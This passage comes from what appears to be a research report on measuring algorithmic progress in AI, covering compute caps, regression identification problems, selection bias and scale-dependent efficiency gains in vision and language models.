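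The causal objection is correct about the shares. A Shapley value divides a gain that has already happened, in this case during a decade when researchers had more compute for experiments every year. But algorithmic progress would not necessarily stop under a cap on the size of single runs, since such a cap need not reduce the total compute for research. The dispute is about how large the experiments have to be.

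*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, and nine needed almost none. This is some evidence for the first commenter's view, and it is stronger because Barnett's limit applies to all of a paper's experiments together, which is stricter than a limit on each run. However, the totals leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing in large models. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the requirement also rose about 2.5-fold a year.

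Small experiments can also fail to show how useful a method is. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a change to language models that saves memory. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mainly on small models, where it made little difference, and it became important only as models grew. If many improvements are like this, a cap on the size of training runs also limits part of the gain from algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that such a cap would therefore be more effective than earlier estimates implied.

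Limiting the total compute for research would be a different policy. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With these assumed exponents, halving research compute would slow progress by about 27%. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also assumes that investment in compute feeds algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in one slows the other.

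If algorithms and compute contribute equally to progress, a halt to larger training runs would double the time that further progress takes, assuming algorithms keep improving at full speed. If algorithmic progress depends at all on large runs, the delay would be longer, so a doubling is closer to the low end of what to expect than to the high end.

AI developers have also begun to discuss limits that do not depend on the size of a training run. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such a limit would apply whether an improvement came from compute or from algorithms. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it would not capture gains from the reinforcement learning that follows.

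## Whether the trend over time measures better algorithms

Erdil and Besiroglu interpret the effect of the year as algorithmic progress. But researchers also used more training compute as the decade went on, so later models usually had both better methods and more compute. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the regression separates these two effects.

### Separating the year from the compute

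Suppose that every developer had increased training compute exactly fourfold a year. The logarithm of compute would then equal 1.386 × (year − 2012), and the compute index in the formula would become

C = α₁ + (α_year + 1.386 × α_compute) × (year − 2012)

The data would determine only the sum in brackets. With the published coefficients that sum is 0.372, but other pairs of coefficients give the same sum and very different halving times (this illustration is not in the paper):

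| α_compute | α_year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.234 | 3.6 months |
| 0.154 (published) | 0.159 | 8.1 months |
| 0.200 | 0.095 | 17.5 months |

All three pairs would fit such data equally well. In reality, some papers used much more compute than others from the same year, and comparing them shows the effect of compute alone. The regression can then attribute the remaining improvement between years to algorithms. One of the paper's authors confirmed this account in an online discussion. The published interval for α_compute contains all three values in the table, which helps explain why the interval for the halving time is so wide.

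The differences within a year are large enough to estimate these basic effects, but not to show whether compute and algorithms are complements, meaning that a balanced mix works better than a lopsided one. A commenter suggested comparing a 2022 model with a 2021 model that has k times its compute and a 2020 model that has k² times its compute. If the 2021 model beats both of the others for some k, compute and algorithms are probably complements. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, the compute index of the 2021 model is exactly halfway between the other two, so it can never be the highest. The author acknowledged that the formula assumes compute and algorithms can replace each other, and that the data did not establish this.

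The author explained the difficulty with a production function that economists use, which in its simplest form is

output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × efficiency^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here efficiency is the quality of the algorithms, and a lower ρ means stronger complementarity. When the two inputs are nearly in balance,

ln(output) ≈ ½ ln(compute) + ½ ln(efficiency) + (ρ/8) × (ln(compute/efficiency))²

ρ appears only in the last term, which is close to zero near balance. With ρ = −1, output is 6% lower than with ρ = 0 when one input is twice the other, and 43% lower when it is ten times the other. Developers mostly train models near the balance that is normal for their time, so the dataset has few of the extreme cases that would reveal ρ. The author expected some complementarity in those cases.

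### The same method applied to language models

Ho, Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2024. They used 231 models, each scored on predicting text from Wikipedia or from Penn Treebank, an older test collection. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and assumed that better algorithms raise the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of training text by constant percentages each year. They estimated a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

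The results differed more on how much of the improvement came from algorithms. The vision study found that algorithms and compute contributed about equally, but in language models algorithms accounted for only 5% to 40% of the improvement. Their share was largest in the step from a 2012 network to a 2016 one and smallest in the step from a 2018 model to GPT-2 in 2019. Ho and colleagues favor the explanation that compute budgets grew faster than algorithms improved. Between 2014 and 2023, training compute grew about a million-fold, while their halving times imply a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms.

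The language study's similar halving time gives only limited support to the vision estimate. Both studies use published results, assume a constant rate of progress and take at most three models from a paper, so a flaw in this approach would affect both. The intervals are also wide enough that the close agreement is partly luck, and there is no particular reason to expect the two fields to progress at the same speed. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a wider interval for the language study, calculated from updated data, of 1.5-fold to 64-fold gains a year, or halving times of about 20 months to 2 months.

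Ho and colleagues acknowledge some weaknesses in their estimate. Every comparison in their dataset shows a gain of less than 10,000-fold, so the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. When they left out all transformers, the design behind modern language models, the central estimate hardly changed, but it was no longer statistically distinguishable from no progress. They also tried formulas in which the scaling exponents differ or change over time, so that the compute saved by better algorithms can depend on a model's size. These formulas predicted the results of models held out of the fit almost as well as the preferred formula did, so the data give little reason to believe that better algorithms reduce compute by the same proportion at every scale.

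### Selection bias

Both regressions treat differences in algorithm quality between developers in the same year as random noise. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the result. A developer can test an algorithm in small experiments before deciding how much to spend on the main training run. The size of the run may then depend on the algorithm's quality, which the dataset does not record.

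Whitfill works through a simplified case with one input, the amount of training data:

ln(loss) = constant − β × ln(data) − β_year × year − β × ε

ε is the amount by which a developer's algorithms are better than the average for that year. The regression leaves out this last term. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the regression credits the data with part of what the algorithms achieved, so its estimate of β is too high. Its estimate of β_year is too low, because datasets grew over time and the inflated β already explains some of the yearly improvement. The estimated rate of progress is β_year/β, so both errors make progress look slower than it was. If developers with better algorithms use less data, both errors make it look faster.

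In a large sample, the bias in the yearly rate is

bias = −(true rate + g) × s/(V + s)

g is the yearly growth in ln(data), s is the covariance between ln(data) and ε, and V is the variance in ln(data) that remains after removing its trend over time. V is the variation that allows the regression to separate the year from the input in the first place. The less of it there is, the more damage a given amount of selection does.

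The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, since both take strong engineering. But a company with much better algorithms may be able to lead the field with less data than its rivals, and so have less reason to collect more.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill took the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study and simulated results with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures too seriously, because they depend on how much algorithm quality is assumed to vary between developers.

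The bias in the language study may also make progress look too fast. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. Because the rate of progress is β_year/β, Whitfill tentatively concludes that Ho and colleagues overstated algorithmic progress about ninefold. They had attributed their low value to the scale of the models in their dataset, and Whitfill agrees that the two figures could differ for many reasons besides selection.

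Whitfill says that the problem applies to almost all estimates from observational data, but does not calculate the size of the error for computer vision. A ninefold error seems unlikely there, because it would mean a true halving time of nearly seven years, and so only about a twofold reduction in compute over the period in which Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold one. Hernandez and Brown trained the models themselves, so developers' choices of compute could not bias their result in this way. A smaller error is quite possible. If the true halving time were the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found, Erdil and Besiroglu would have overstated the rate of progress by a factor of about 1.8.

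One way to reduce the bias is to estimate the effect of compute separately, from models that share the same algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined scores on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. Then they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to measure how capability rises with compute. Attributing the rest of the improvement to algorithms gave an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year. The estimate varied by generation, from about fourfold a year using Llama 2 to about twentyfold using Llama 3.1, and the full range of uncertainty ran from no gain to 50-fold. The method removes one source of bias but makes the estimate depend heavily on a handful of models from one company.

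### Gains that grow with scale

Even an unbiased regression would be misleading if algorithmic progress does not have a single rate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in language models. They replaced the modern components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs (an earlier type of language network) to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual reductions gives a factor of 21.7, so combining separate measurements of each invention can overstate their joint effect.

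They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to compute^−0.093 for the transformer and compute^−0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. According to the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4 (this report's calculation).

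In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more training text, a change that also matters more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical compute budget for a leading model in 2023. They estimate that the transformer reduces the compute needed 352-fold, the better division 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

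This complicates any trend over time. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, but the share of compute it saved kept growing as training compute grew, and a regression can count that growth as new algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of modern transformers trained with increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't improve when measured against a standard transformer.

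The main objection is that the experiments were tiny. Discussing an earlier version of the paper in its newsletter, Epoch AI noted that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP and that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. That is still roughly true of the current version. Making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger would move the total to 485-fold or 35,860-fold, even with the curves anchored to the measured results. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout that range, so the finding that savings grow with scale is more secure than the total.

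Gundlach and colleagues studied only language models, but Erdil and Besiroglu had noted a similar effect in vision, where Karpathy's miniature Vision Transformer did poorly with the compute of a 1989 network. Newer training methods did help at this very small scale. According to Ho and colleagues, Karpathy cut the 1989 network's error rate by 60% in the same project by modernising its training while keeping its original size.

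Hernandez and Brown's experiment gives some evidence that the savings from newer methods did not grow quickly with scale among earlier image classifiers. If they had, progress should have looked faster at the harder of the two accuracy levels tested, but the halving time was nearly the same at both. However, the models predate Vision Transformers, and the two levels are not far apart in scale. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula cannot test for this effect because it has no term that lets the value of newer methods vary with compute. Their nine-month estimate is therefore an average over both the decade and the compute budgets developers happened to use.

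Scale dependence also affects forecasts of whether AI could accelerate its own development. Many depend on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In the usual models, once AI has automated software research, progress speeds up if r is above 1, even with a fixed amount of hardware, and slows down if r is below 1. One estimate from computer vision data puts r at about 1.4. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that past growth in training runs inflates such estimates, because runs could not keep growing in the same way with fixed hardware.

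Davidson expects the effect to be small when a company compares its latest algorithms with those of a year earlier, since compute grows only modestly in between. The error could be larger in a trend fitted to a decade of growing compute budgets. If the growth rate behind the vision estimate were overstated by more than 40%, the true r would be below 1.

### Current estimates

The slowest of the recent estimates comes from a contest to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), calculates that efficiency at this size improved 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, with the data held constant. That is a halving time of about 17 months, close to what Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers. The contest leaves out gains that appear only in larger models, but some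 of the winning tricks may work only at this size, which would make progress look faster than it is. Including better data and better use of it raises the estimate to about 2.2-fold a year, though Gundlach considers this much less certain.

Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, but this includes gains from better data and from the further training that follows pretraining. Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce such a rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so tenfold a year would imply a million-fold difference in efficiency between two models whose designs are not that different. Better data, including text produced by other models, probably explains part of the rate. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the compute, not counting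 the compute used to train BERT.

Many of the models in Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate trained on the same ImageNet images, so better data collection cannot explain the trend among them. In this respect, their regression comes closer to measuring algorithmic progress than most estimates for language models do.

AI companies have more complete records of their own training runs but rarely publish them. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research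 on algorithms, even without much larger training runs. If the frontier has advanced without a large increase in training compute, recent progress cannot come only from older inventions becoming more valuable at larger scales.
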